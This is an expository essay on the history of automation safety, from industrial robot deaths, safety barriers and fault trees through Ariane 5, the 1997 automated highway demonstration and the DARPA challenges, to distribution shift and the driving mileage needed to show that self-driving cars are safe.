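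Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died on 4 July 1981 at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan. He climbed over a safety barrier to check a faulty robot, and its arm pinned him against another machine. Opening the barrier would have cut the robot's power, but climbing over it did not. Most accounts suggest that he then switched the robot on by accident. The robot repeated recorded positions, so it could not have identified Urada as a threat to its mission and worked out how to eliminate him, as claimed in a book by Gabriel Hallevy that Hale quotes.

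Williams is usually called the first person killed by a robot, though this depends on whether a storage vehicle counts as a robot. The CDC described a later death, in July 1984, as the first documented case in the United States. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin investigated that death for the government's workplace safety institute in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (1986).

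The victim had fifteen years' experience in die casting and had just finished a week of robot training. His robot took a casting out of one machine, dipped it in a tank and put it into a press, in 27 steps lasting about a minute. A rail with an interlocked gate surrounded part of the cell but left gaps of 32 and 19 inches beside the machinery. He went in while the robot was running, possibly to blow scrap metal off the floor with an air hose. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole, and the robot stalled but kept pressing. Co-workers could not free him with the robot's hand-held control unit, but the director of manufacturing eventually freed him with one from another robot. The man died five days later.

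The company had installed the pole as a safety device to stop the arm if it swung out of control. Nobody had noticed that the pole created a place where the robot could crush someone.

Sanderson and colleagues compared this death with four in Japan, one of them almost certainly Urada's. All five victims knew the machines and had gone in to fix something they thought was wrong, such as a defective part. The International Labour Organization blamed most robot accidents on human error, according to Reuters' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. The victims did break rules or ignore barriers, but the cells produced scrap, jams and faulty parts that the robots could not handle, so somebody had to go in regularly to restore the order the robots depended on.

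### Cages, gates and light curtains

Japan acted first, with rules that took effect in July 1983. Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito, who describe the rules in *Labor Law*, a review of that year's Japanese legislation, thought they had come late. Employers had to take measures such as putting railings or fences around running robots. During an inspection, they had to prevent anyone else from operating the robot, for instance by stopping it and locking the switch.

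In the United States, an industry association wrote the first robot safety standard, ANSI/RIA R15.06, which GlobalSpec's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* dates to 13 June 1986. In a draft that Sanderson and colleagues had seen, chains, ropes, railings and painted lines counted only as warnings, and greater hazards might require a six-foot chain-link fence with an interlocked gate. The draft also required a slow speed on any robot capable of dangerous movement, which matters to people who have to program the robot from inside the fence.

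OSHA (1987) told its staff that they could use the standard. Unlike the British railway law of 1889, the standard was not compulsory. OSHA's *Robotics* page still lists no regulation specific to robots, though the industry has revised its standard several times, most recently in 2025.

Opening an interlocked gate interrupts a current that the robot needs to run, much as a broken wire interrupts the current in Robinson's track circuit. A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, does the same job without a gate. When something blocks a beam, the control circuit stops the machine, as ISHN's *Machine safeguarding for robotics* explains. Pressure-sensitive mats also stop the machine when someone steps on them.

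The curtain has to be far enough from the robot for the machine to stop before a person reaches it. If the sensor, controls and brakes together need half a second, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres before the robot stops. The designer therefore puts the curtain at least 0.8 metres beyond the robot's reach, plus an allowance for an outstretched arm.

Barriers had critics, as automatic signals had in Tyler's day. Sanderson and colleagues reported a trend in some European countries towards less guarding, meant to avoid a false sense of security and encourage self-discipline. The 1984 death does not support this approach well, because the victim had been trained and warned several times, and he could still walk around the rail. His employer later closed the gaps with a chain-link fence.

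Fences also left robot programmers and repair workers exposed. The CDC cited small surveys of nonfatal robot injuries in which unauthorised entry accounted for only about 11% of injuries in Japan and 5% in Sweden. The largest share happened during programming or repair. Nobody had good figures on how much any barrier reduced the risk, or on how many injuries robots had prevented by taking over dangerous jobs.

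### Fault trees and common causes

Safety engineers could calculate the risks in a fenced cell from the failure rates of its parts. Thousands of identical switches opened and closed under similar conditions, so a manufacturer could count how many failed. Engineers then combined these failure rates in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the events that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for a US missile system.

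Here is a small tree for a robot moving while a person is inside its cage. Any one of three branches is enough to cause this:

- The person opens the gate, **and** switch A fails to cut the power, **and** switch B fails to cut the power.
- The person gets in without opening the gate while the robot is running.
- Somebody restarts the robot while the person is inside.

If each of the gate's two switches fails once in every 1,000 openings, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million openings. A gate that workers open 5,000 times a year would then fail about once in 200 years.

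Now suppose that 5% of each switch's failures are common-cause failures, due for example to metal dust, a wiring mistake or a worker who has taped both switches shut. Engineers write this share as β and the failure probability of one switch as p:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009

The result is about 1 in 20,000, or once in four years for the same gate. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes, so adding another switch of the same kind hardly helps:

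| Identical switches | All failures independent | 5% of failures disable every switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |

Two different kinds of switch, mounted in different places, would be better, because fewer causes could affect both. The 5% is usually a judgement, because any one factory has too few of these failures to measure it. The result depends heavily on this figure. At 1%, the two switches would fail together about once in 90,000 openings.

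The other branches of the tree matter even more. If one entry in 1,000 is over the fence of a running robot, people face a moving robot at least that often, however good the gate switches are. None of the five deaths that Sanderson and colleagues describe involved a failed gate switch. Victims climbed over something or walked around it, and in two cases somebody restarted a robot too soon. Engineers can add these events to the tree, but they can't look up how often a tired operator will climb a fence, as they can with the failure rate of a switch.

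### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The people who went into the cages were doing what the robots could not. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made this the centre of a general argument about automated work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants with continuous processes, where operators sit in a control room. She argued that designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate him, but leave him the tasks they can't think how to automate, whether or not a person can do them well.

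He usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge gave several reasons why he would do this badly:

- **Lost skill.** An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner.
- **Lost knowledge.** People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were living off the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.
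- **No feel for the current situation.** Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to learn what the process was doing. Somebody who has to take over in a hurry gets no such time.
- **Failing attention.** Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

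Operators also take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Suppose a plant needs manual control once a year and four crews share the shifts. Each crew then gets to practise on a real failure about once every four years. If engineers make the automatic system ten times as reliable, the interval becomes 40 years, about the length of a career. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training.

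An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault, such as a slow leak, by compensating for it and keeping the readings normal until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Bainbridge's remedies depended on how quickly a failure develops and whether the process can be stopped safely. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough, and if engineers can't make one reliable enough and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. In slower cases, operators could control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators also need to practise general strategies. Written procedures can't cover unforeseen faults either,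 and Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't apply.

She bases her argument on other people's experiments and some examples from industry, so her paper doesn't measure how often takeovers fail. The experiments on attention are her strongest evidence. In one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Her reasoning applies wherever a person rarely has to step in, including to the remote staff who now help driverless taxis.

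### Ariane 5, 1996

A rocket in flight has no operator who can take the controls, and it can't stop. Its designers therefore rely on backups. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European launcher, veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds after its main engine started. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to two guidance units that measured the rocket's position and movement. Every part of them had worked as designed. The designers had taken over the software, almost unchanged, from the successful Ariane 4, and it failed because the new rocket flew differently:

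1. One function in the software aligned the guidance unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, well into the flight, so that controllers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the designers left it in.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4. A number related to that velocity grew beyond 32,767, the largest value that fitted in the 16 bits the software had reserved for it.
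3. Converting the number therefore caused an error. Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they believed that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin.
4. The unit reported the error and shut itself down, as its specification required.
5. The main computer tried to switch to the backup unit. The backup had identical hardware and software and was processing the same flight, so it had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.
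6. The main computer then read the failed unit's error report as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke up and destroyed itself.

Shutting down would have been sensible if a component had worn out, because the backup's components would probably still have worked and the rocket would have flown on. The Board criticised the Ariane programme's culture of dealing only with random hardware failures. Software doesn't wear out, and two identical copies with the same input make the same mistake. In the formula for the gate switches, β is then 1, so two units fail together exactly as often as a single unit would fail. The Board recommended that such sensors always keep sending their best estimate, even after an error.

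The rocket met no unexpected conditions. Engineers had calculated its flight path in advance, but the project partners had agreed to leave the path out of the guidance unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit against it. In simulations of the whole flight, other software replaced the two guidance units, partly on the assumption that earlier tests and use on Ariane 4 had proved them. According to the Board, a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the fault.

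The specification also did not state the unit's operating limits. The Board wanted to require this statement for every critical device, because anyone comparing the limits with the planned flight could have seen that Ariane 5 would exceed them.

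## Roads, 1920 to 1998: partial control and the automated highway

Railway companies and factory owners could keep people out because they owned the site, but city streets were public. In American cities around 1910, pedestrians, pushcart vendors, playing children, wagons and streetcars shared the roadway. According to *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007), most people considered a street open to anyone who didn't endanger or obstruct others.

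Cars upset this arrangement because they were fast. Even with modern brakes, a driver who takes a second to react needs about 6 metres to stop from 10 mph and about 26 metres from 30 mph. Norton estimates that well over 210,000 Americans died in traffic accidents from 1920 to 1929, three or four times as many as in the decade before. In cities, about three in four of the dead were pedestrians. Half of the pedestrians killed were under 18, according to the University of Virginia (2006), where Norton teaches.

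### Slowing the car or clearing the street

At first, most parents, police and judges wanted to restrict cars. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was 10 mph, but police could hardly enforce such limits. Many people therefore wanted every car to have a governor, a device that caps its speed. In 1923 more than a tenth of Cincinnati's population, 42,000 people, signed petitions for a local law requiring governors that would shut off the engine at 25 mph. Local car businesses paid for a large campaign against the plan, and voters rejected it by a wide margin.

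Speed governors would have made cars fit the existing street. After Cincinnati, the car industry worked harder to change the street to suit cars, which Floridi calls enveloping. It could not put up fences, so it used law and ridicule to keep pedestrians out of the roadway.

A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a "jaywalker" was originally someone who got in the way of other pedestrians. Motoring groups promoted a new meaning, a person who crossed the road in the wrong place. Pedestrians ignored painted crosswalks, and when police in Kansas City tried to keep people out of the roadway, some women attacked them with parasols. Because rules alone had not worked, safety campaigns tried embarrassment. Boy Scouts handed cards to offenders, and in a New York parade a slow Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker. In Detroit in 1925, a jury of schoolchildren convicted a twelve-year-old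 of jaywalking and sentenced him to wash blackboards for a week.

The industry also tried to influence newspaper coverage of accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce gave newspapers forms for reporting accidents and sent back its own statistics on who was to blame. Before the first forms came in, one of its leaders had announced that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that it was fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90% of accidents, and he suspected a smokescreen.

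Los Angeles combined publicity with law. Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old doctoral student, drafted a traffic ordinance for a commission dominated by car interests, and it took effect in January 1925. Downtown, pedestrians had to keep to the crosswalks and obey the signals. Where there was no signal, they could raise a hand to make drivers stop. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while every radio station broadcast talks about the rules. Police then whistled at offenders in front of a crowd but arrested few of them, so judges had fewer chances to question the rules. A year later, a reporter found pedestrians obeying the signals just as drivers did. But pedestrians didn't use their right to stop a car with a raised hand, because they didn't believe drivers would stop.

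Other cities copied the ordinance. By 1930 most Americans agreed, some of them grudgingly, that streets were mainly for motor vehicles. Children lost a place to play, and pedestrians lost the right to cross where they liked.

Norton, in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, denies that this was a natural evolution or the choice of a democratic majority. Other historians argue that Americans simply preferred to drive. Norton has good evidence that the industry organised the change, but it is harder to tell whether the outcome would have been different without its efforts. The industry won the Cincinnati vote, though after one-sided spending, and the speed and weight of cars already let drivers force people off the road.

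Custom also gave only partial control over pedestrians. Many people kept crossing wherever they thought it was safe. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was doing so in Tempe, Arizona.

### Signals, signs and motorways

A traffic signal lets conflicting streams of traffic through a crossroads in turn, as a signal box does at a railway junction. Cleveland installed an electric one in 1914. Engineers can wire a signal so that it never shows green to conflicting streams at once, which is a form of interlocking. But roads have no equivalent of the trackside arm that applies a train's brakes if it passes a red signal. A power cut also leaves the traffic signal dark instead of red, so drivers have to know what to do without it.

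Standard signs leave drivers less to interpret. American highway officials published a national manual of signs, signals and markings in 1935 so that drivers from other states would not have to work out what local signs meant.

Motorways, or limited-access highways, go much further. The United States began building its Interstate network of them in 1956. They remove some hazards almost completely but only reduce others:

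| Hazard | What motorway operators do about it | What drivers still meet |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing traffic | Carry other roads over or under | Cars joining and leaving at ramps |
| Walkers | Ban them and fence the edges | People who get out of broken-down cars |
| Oncoming traffic | Separate the two directions | An occasional wrong-way driver |
| Breakdowns | Provide a hard shoulder | Cars that stop in a traffic lane |
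| Roadworks | Put out signs and cones | Shifted lanes, workers close to traffic |
| Debris | Send out patrols | Whatever has fallen since the last patrol |
| Weather | Drain and salt the surface | Fog, ice, heavy rain |
| Other drivers | Rely on licences and traffic law | Mistakes, tiredness, drink |

In the mid-1990s, urban Interstates carried nearly 15% of American motor traffic but had 5% of the fatal crashes, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998). Their fatal crash rate per mile driven was about 30% of the rate on all other roads. Road design probably accounts for much of the difference, though congestion also slows urban traffic.

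Human drivers deal with all the hazards in the last column. To replace drivers, engineers had to exclude those hazards too or build cars that could handle them.

### The 1991 mandate

General Motors exhibited a vision of driverless cars at the New York World's Fair in 1939, and in the 1950s it built a car that followed a buried cable. In 1991 Congress ordered the Secretary of Transportation to develop a prototype of an automated highway and vehicle. The goal was to have the first fully automated road or test track operating by 1997.

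Supporters hoped to relieve congestion and prevent crashes. *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) noted that traffic was growing much faster than the road network, and that a new lane in a crowded city could cost as much as $100 million a mile. It also noted that drivers were at least partly to blame for 90% of accidents. Automation might not prevent all of these, since automated cars can make mistakes too. Early studies for the programme estimated that automation could prevent between 26% and 85% of crashes on urban Interstates.

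In late 1994 the Department of Transportation set up the National Automated Highway System Consortium. Its nine members included General Motors, the California Department of Transportation, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California at Berkeley. The government planned to spend about $20 million a year for seven years, and the consortium was to choose one design and test a prototype by 2002.

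A small automated road already existed at Westrack, a test site for road surfaces in Nevada. Four automated trucks, each pulling three trailers, followed a buried cable around a 2.9 km oval and covered more than 800,000 km. Where the cable was slightly out of line, every truck swerved at the same spot on every lap. The trucks wore grooves in the asphalt there and eventually became hard to control, so workers had to replace the cable and repave that section. The passing trucks also dragged the cable along its conduit until it snapped. Thorpe and colleagues thought the system did its job admirably but might not suit mass use.

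### Eight Buicks on Interstate 15

The consortium held its demonstration from 7 to 10 August 1997 on 7.6 miles of carpool lanes on Interstate 15 near San Diego. Concrete barriers separated these lanes from the rest of the motorway, and there were no ramps along the way.

Berkeley's research programme, PATH, ran eight Buicks in a platoon, a close formation under automatic control. California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways* explains how the cars steered. Workers had buried magnets about 1.2 metres apart along the middle of the lane. Sensors under each car's bumpers measured the magnetic field, and a computer used the measurements to calculate the car's distance from the centre and turn the steering wheel. Some magnets lay north pole up and others south pole up, in a pattern that encoded the bends ahead. The system didn't rely on a view of the road, so it could work in snow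 or fog.

Each car measured the gap ahead by radar. It also received radio updates, 50 times a second, on the speed and acceleration of the car in front and the platoon's leader. A car at the back could therefore start braking as soon as the leader did, without waiting for the cars in between to slow down. The cars kept 6.5 metres apart, to within 10 centimetres at a steady speed. During the run, one car left the platoon, drove in the next lane for a mile and rejoined at the back.

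The reason for driving so close together was capacity. Suppose each car is 5 metres long and the gaps are 4 metres. A platoon of eight is then 8 × 5 + 7 × 4 = 68 metres long. With 60 metres between platoons, each takes up 128 metres of lane. At 30 metres per second, 108,000 metres of traffic pass a given point every hour, so the lane carries

108,000 ÷ 128 × 8 = 6,750 cars an hour.

Human drivers manage about 2,000, or one car every 54 metres. The same calculation gives these results for other arrangements:

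| Arrangement at 30 m/s | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|
| Single automated cars, 60 m apart | 1,660 |
| Human drivers | About 2,000 |
| Platoons of 8, 6.5 m gaps | 5,940 |
| Platoons of 8, 4 m gaps | 6,750 |
| Platoons of 20, 1 m gaps | 12,070 |

Automation by itself adds nothing if every car keeps a long gap. The gain comes from having eight or twenty cars share one.

These capacity estimates assume an ideal lane. California PATH calculated about 5,700 cars an hour for the demonstration's spacing at 65 mph, then subtracted a quarter to account for cars entering and leaving, which left 4,300. In an early proposal for 20-car platoons, *Sketch of an IVHS Systems Architecture*, Varaiya and Shladover (1991) expected three or four times the existing capacity. They noted that nobody had verified the traffic models behind this estimate, and they left emergencies for a later paper.

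Platoons also need longer gaps in the rain. Block working on the railways keeps trains far enough apart that each can stop before reaching the one ahead, even if that train is standing still. On a dry road, a gap of 60 metres between platoons is nearly enough for this, since a car braking at 7 m/s² stops from 30 m/s in 64 metres. On a wet road, braking at 4 m/s², it needs about 113 metres. Widening the gap to that distance would cut the flow from 6,750 to about 4,800 cars an hour.

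Cars in a platoon are too close together to stop separately. The designers argued that this was safe because the cars could not build up much difference in speed before they touched. Suppose the car in front brakes at 7 m/s² from 30 m/s and the car behind, starting at the same moment, manages only 5 m/s². With a 1-metre gap they touch at a relative speed of 2 m/s, and with a 4-metre gap at 4 m/s. With 15 metres they collide at nearly 8 m/s, and with more than about 26 metres they don't collide at all. So cars should be either very close together or far apart. According to the Transportation Research Board, the consortium's computer models gave similar results. Platoons had more collisions than automated cars travelling separately, but fewer at high speed, and they were safer overall once a lane carried more than 3,500 cars an hour.

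The calculation assumes that nothing disables several cars at once. A patch of oil or a fallen load could affect the whole platoon, as snow affected a row of signals at Abbots Ripton.

The driver's role was also unclear. Thorpe and colleagues explain that the platoon system locked drivers out because human reflexes were too slow for the short gaps between cars. Anyone who wanted to drive had to ask, then wait until the car had left the platoon. Yet according to California PATH's description, the system would tell the driver to intervene if the car's steering, throttle or brake mechanism failed, which is the kind of design Bainbridge had criticised.

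### Carnegie Mellon's free agents

Carnegie Mellon brought two cars, two city buses and a partly automated minivan, and called them "free agents" because they could drive without magnets or a platoon. A camera behind the windscreen filmed the road. Software converted the image into a view from above, then tried different curves to find the one that best matched the visible lines, such as lane markers, joints in the surface and the edge of the shoulder. Radar and laser sensors detected other vehicles and obstacles.

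In one run, a car detected a plastic barrel in its lane, steered around it and radioed the position to the vehicles behind, which changed lanes before their own sensors had picked it up. Later it found the lane blocked and stopped. The two approaches differed in almost every respect:

| | Berkeley's platoon | Carnegie Mellon's free agents |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Keep them out with barriers and inspections of loads | Detect and avoid them |
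| Driver | Locked out while in the platoon | Can take over at any time, as with cruise control |
| Distance to the car ahead | 6.5 metres | About 1.5 seconds, or 37 metres at 55 mph |
| Other traffic | Automated cars only | Automated and ordinary cars together |
| Introduction | Needs special lanes first | One vehicle at a time |

The free agents did not show that they could cope with an open road. Their team had arranged the traffic to make lane changes easy, and the vehicles drove behind the same concrete barriers as the platoon. A safety driver could overpower the steering motor at any moment.

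The mileage was also far too small to show that either system was safe. Automated vehicles covered about 8,000 miles during the demonstration and dress rehearsals. American drivers at the time averaged about 59 million miles per death.

### Why the programme ended

The Department of Transportation had begun to lose interest before the demonstration. In late 1996 it started planning a different programme, for devices that would warn drivers or brake in an emergency and that manufacturers could sell within a decade. In December 1997, short of money after the 1991 law expired, it told the consortium that funding would stop the following September.

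The department had also asked the National Research Council for an outside review. The council's committee, working through the Transportation Research Board, agreed with the decision to stop. It objected mainly to choosing one national design within seven years, when so much besides the technology was unsettled. State officials doubted that they could pay for special lanes or justify them to voters who couldn't afford the cars. Carmakers worried that they would be liable for crashes that had previously been the driver's fault. The committee did not conclude that automated highways were technically impossible, and its members disagreed about whether they might come eventually.

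The committee also criticised the government for setting up the consortium to both evaluate and promote automated highways. The consortium's own models showed that mixing automated and ordinary cars would add little capacity, but state officials disliked the alternative of special lanes, so the consortium was reluctant to drop either option. It reported that experts at a workshop expected little effect on land use, but the committee found no such conclusion in the workshop's draft report. The consortium's members had to agree on major decisions, which made it hard to change course when the government's priorities shifted.

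Thorpe and colleagues, who had worked on the programme, instead attributed its end to politics and funding priorities. They thought it was on schedule and within budget. They were hardly neutral, but the two accounts are compatible, because a programme can meet its milestones while its final goal remains out of reach.

### Special lanes or ordinary roads

The best argument for special lanes is capacity. A lane of automated cars driving independently, 1.5 seconds apart at 30 m/s, would carry about 2,160 cars an hour, barely more than with human drivers. Special lanes also simplify the engineering, because barriers keep out most of what a car would otherwise have to recognise.

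But a special lane does little good until many people own cars that can use it. Suppose a motorway has four full lanes in each direction, carrying 8,000 cars an hour, and the state converts one of the four to platoons. If a tenth of the cars have the equipment, 800 an hour use the new lane and the other 7,200 have to share three lanes that can carry 6,000. Congestion is worse than before until a quarter of the cars have the equipment, and drivers have little reason to buy it before the lane exists. The Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program*, a summary of the review, points out a further problem that platoons could not solve, which was feeding the extra cars from the motorway into city streets that were already congested.

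For safety, the argument for ordinary roads is much stronger. Even a perfect system on every urban Interstate could have prevented only the 5% of fatal crashes that happened there, plus those it avoided by drawing traffic from more dangerous roads. Only about 100,000 of the country's roughly 4 million miles of road had limited access, and nobody was going to rebuild the rest. A car with its own sensors could help its driver on any road from the day it was sold.

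Thorpe and colleagues suggested starting with free-agent technology that would at first warn and assist drivers, then adding special lanes for platoons once enough cars could use them. Carmakers have largely followed the first half of this plan. Twenty years after the demonstration, the head of California's transport department, Malcolm Dougherty, told LAist that "we can't put magnets in the pavement everywhere" and that modern cars used cameras to follow the lane lines instead. Some planners still propose dedicated lanes, but driverless taxis now carry passengers on ordinary city streets, which still have pedestrians despite the campaigns of the 1920s to clear them from the road.

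## Learned systems since 2004: situations the designers did not foresee

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted vehicles that could replace soldiers on dangerous supply runs, where convoys can't rely on magnets in the road for guidance. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best one traveled 7.5 miles (DARPA, 2014).

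When DARPA held the race again in October 2005, five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, and Stanford University's Stanley won. The desert environment was partly controlled. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) explains that two hours before the start, each team received a list of 2,935 points that marked out the course, its width and its speed limits. When a fast robot caught up with a slow one, officials paused the slow one so that the other could treat it as a fixed obstacle. Stanley still had to tell driveable ground from rocks and ditches.

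### From written rules to examples

Five lasers on Stanley's roof scanned the ground ahead. At first the software marked an obstacle wherever two nearby points differed in height by more than 15 cm. But an error of half a degree in the car's estimate of its tilt made a point 22 metres away appear 19 cm too high or too low. The rule marked 12.6% of the ground known to be driveable as obstacles, and some of these false obstacles were large enough to force the car off the road.

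The team added a model of how such errors grow with the time between two scans. To set the model's parameters, a person drove the car over clear ground. The software labelled the strip under the car as driveable and a strip on each side as an obstacle, then adjusted the parameters to best separate the two. On separate test data, false obstacles fell to 0.002%.

Stanley's lasers reached far enough ahead for driving at 25 mph, but the team wanted 35 mph, so the camera software learned during the race what the road currently looked like. It used the ground that the lasers had just found clear as an example, and searched for the same colours up to about 70 metres ahead. When Stanley moved from pavement to grass, the software adapted in less than a second. Until then, it classified the grass as undriveable, because all its recent examples were of pavement. The team therefore let the camera control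 only the speed. If the software found no clear road within 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 mph and relied on its lasers.

In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a former air base in California, where eleven robots drove among fifty cars with human drivers. Six robots finished, three of them with some human help. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) describes the winner, Carnegie Mellon's Boss. Its designers knew they could not foresee everything, so they gave it a recovery system that tried gradually riskier manoeuvres whenever Boss got stuck, whatever the reason. If Boss had moved less than a metre in five minutes, it made a random movement. It went into recovery 17 times during the race, and twice made a needless U-turn because its software had wrongly detected a traffic jam.

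The driving contest took place on an air base, where a car's random movements are more acceptable than they would be outside a school. Urmson and colleagues acknowledged that it had no pedestrians, traffic lights, hostile drivers or bumper-to-bumper traffic. They expected machine learning to handle much of the remaining work, because the necessary models were too complicated to write by hand. Five years after the driving contest, a neural network trained on more than a million labelled photographs won an annual image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Developers of automated cars soon adopted such networks.

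### What a test score promises

Developers usually set aside some of their labelled examples at random, train the system on the rest and then test it on the ones they set aside. If the system scores 99%, it should be right about 99% of the time on new cases drawn in the same way. With 10,000 test cases, this estimate is accurate to about 0.2 percentage points. The estimate doesn't apply to cases drawn from somewhere else, and even a small difference can matter. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for the ImageNet contest, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and the accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

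Suppose a model is right on 99% of ordinary cases and 60% of rare ones, such as roads under snow. If rare cases make up 0.1% of the total, it scores

0.999 × 99% + 0.001 × 60% = 98.96%.

Then a storm raises the share of rare cases to 20%:

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 60% = 91.2%.

The model hasn't changed, but it now makes a mistake in one case out of 11 instead of one in 96. The original test could hardly have warned anyone, because the score is almost the same however badly the model handles snow:

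| Accuracy on rare cases | Score when 0.1% of cases are rare | Score when 20% are rare |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.90% | 79.2% |
| 60% | 98.96% | 91.2% |
| 95% | 99.00% | 98.2% |
| 99% | 99.00% | 99.0% |

A developer who wants to know how well the model works in snow has to think of that condition in advance and test the model on it separately.

The storm is an example of covariate shift, one of the main kinds of distribution shift. In the table below, x is what the system observes, y is the right answer and P is a probability.

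| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs, P(x) | The right answer for each input, P(y given x) | Snowy roads become common, but a pedestrian in snow is still a pedestrian |
| Label shift | How often each answer is right, P(y) | What cases with that answer look like, P(x given y) | More people have flu in winter, with the same symptoms |
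| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input, P(y given x) | Sometimes the inputs themselves | The same house sells for less than it would have three months ago |

An input can also belong to a class that was missing from the training data, like a fox shown to a model trained only on cats and dogs.

Label shift can make an alarm useless even if it still detects the same share of ill patients. If 100 patients in 1,000 are ill, an alarm that goes off for 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones produces 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones. If only 10 are ill, it produces 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and staff may start ignoring it. Engineers who know the new proportion can adjust the threshold. Concept shift is harder to repair because the labels on the old examples are no longer right, and somebody has to collect new examples.

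### Why testing can't list everything

The signal engineer of the 1870s could check all 32 positions of five levers. A street scene with 30 features, each present or absent, such as rain, a parked van or a dog, has 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion. Checking them at one test a second would take 34 years. Learned systems are used mainly because they often handle combinations they have not encountered before. But someone still has to think of the 30 features. In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020) ask whether a robot that parks cars will notice a child left on the back seat or a dog under the car, and what it will do if the owner runs after it, yelling. They argue that richer test cases alone can't show that a system will behave safely in situations nobody has thought of.

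Another approach is to drive on real roads, where the surprises arrive by themselves, and count the accidents. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a car would have to drive. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so F, the rate per mile, was 0.0000000109. A car with that rate has a (1 − F)ⁿ chance of driving n miles without a death. To claim with 95% confidence that an automated car is no worse, its makers need a run so long that a car as deadly as human drivers would complete it only 5% of the time:

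(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as safe as human drivers. Injuries are 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

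The calculation treats all miles as alike, but miles driven in sunny Arizona are weak evidence of how well a car will drive in a Boston winter. Miles driven with last year's software count only if this year's software drives at least as well.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that RAND's calculation considers only a car's mileage. Nobody would develop a car without first taking many precautions, so the post argues for calculating how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. This is more realistic, but the result depends on how well founded that confidence was. The post also defends simple calculations that assume ideal conditions, because people still claim great safety on far too little evidence.

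Testers can also estimate how much they haven't met yet. The method comes from Alan Turing, who used it in wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ cases seen.

In the earlier example, a car meets each of 10,000 kinds of hazard once in 100 million miles. In ten million miles, a test fleet meets about 1,000 hazards of some 950 kinds, of which about 905 turn up exactly once. Without knowing how many kinds there are, the engineers can divide 905 by 1,000 and conclude that the next hazard has about a 90% chance of being of a new kind. This is correct, since about 9,050 of the 10,000 kinds are still missing from their list. The fleet would have to drive about 69 million miles in total to reduce that chance to 50%, and 460 million to reduce it to 1%.

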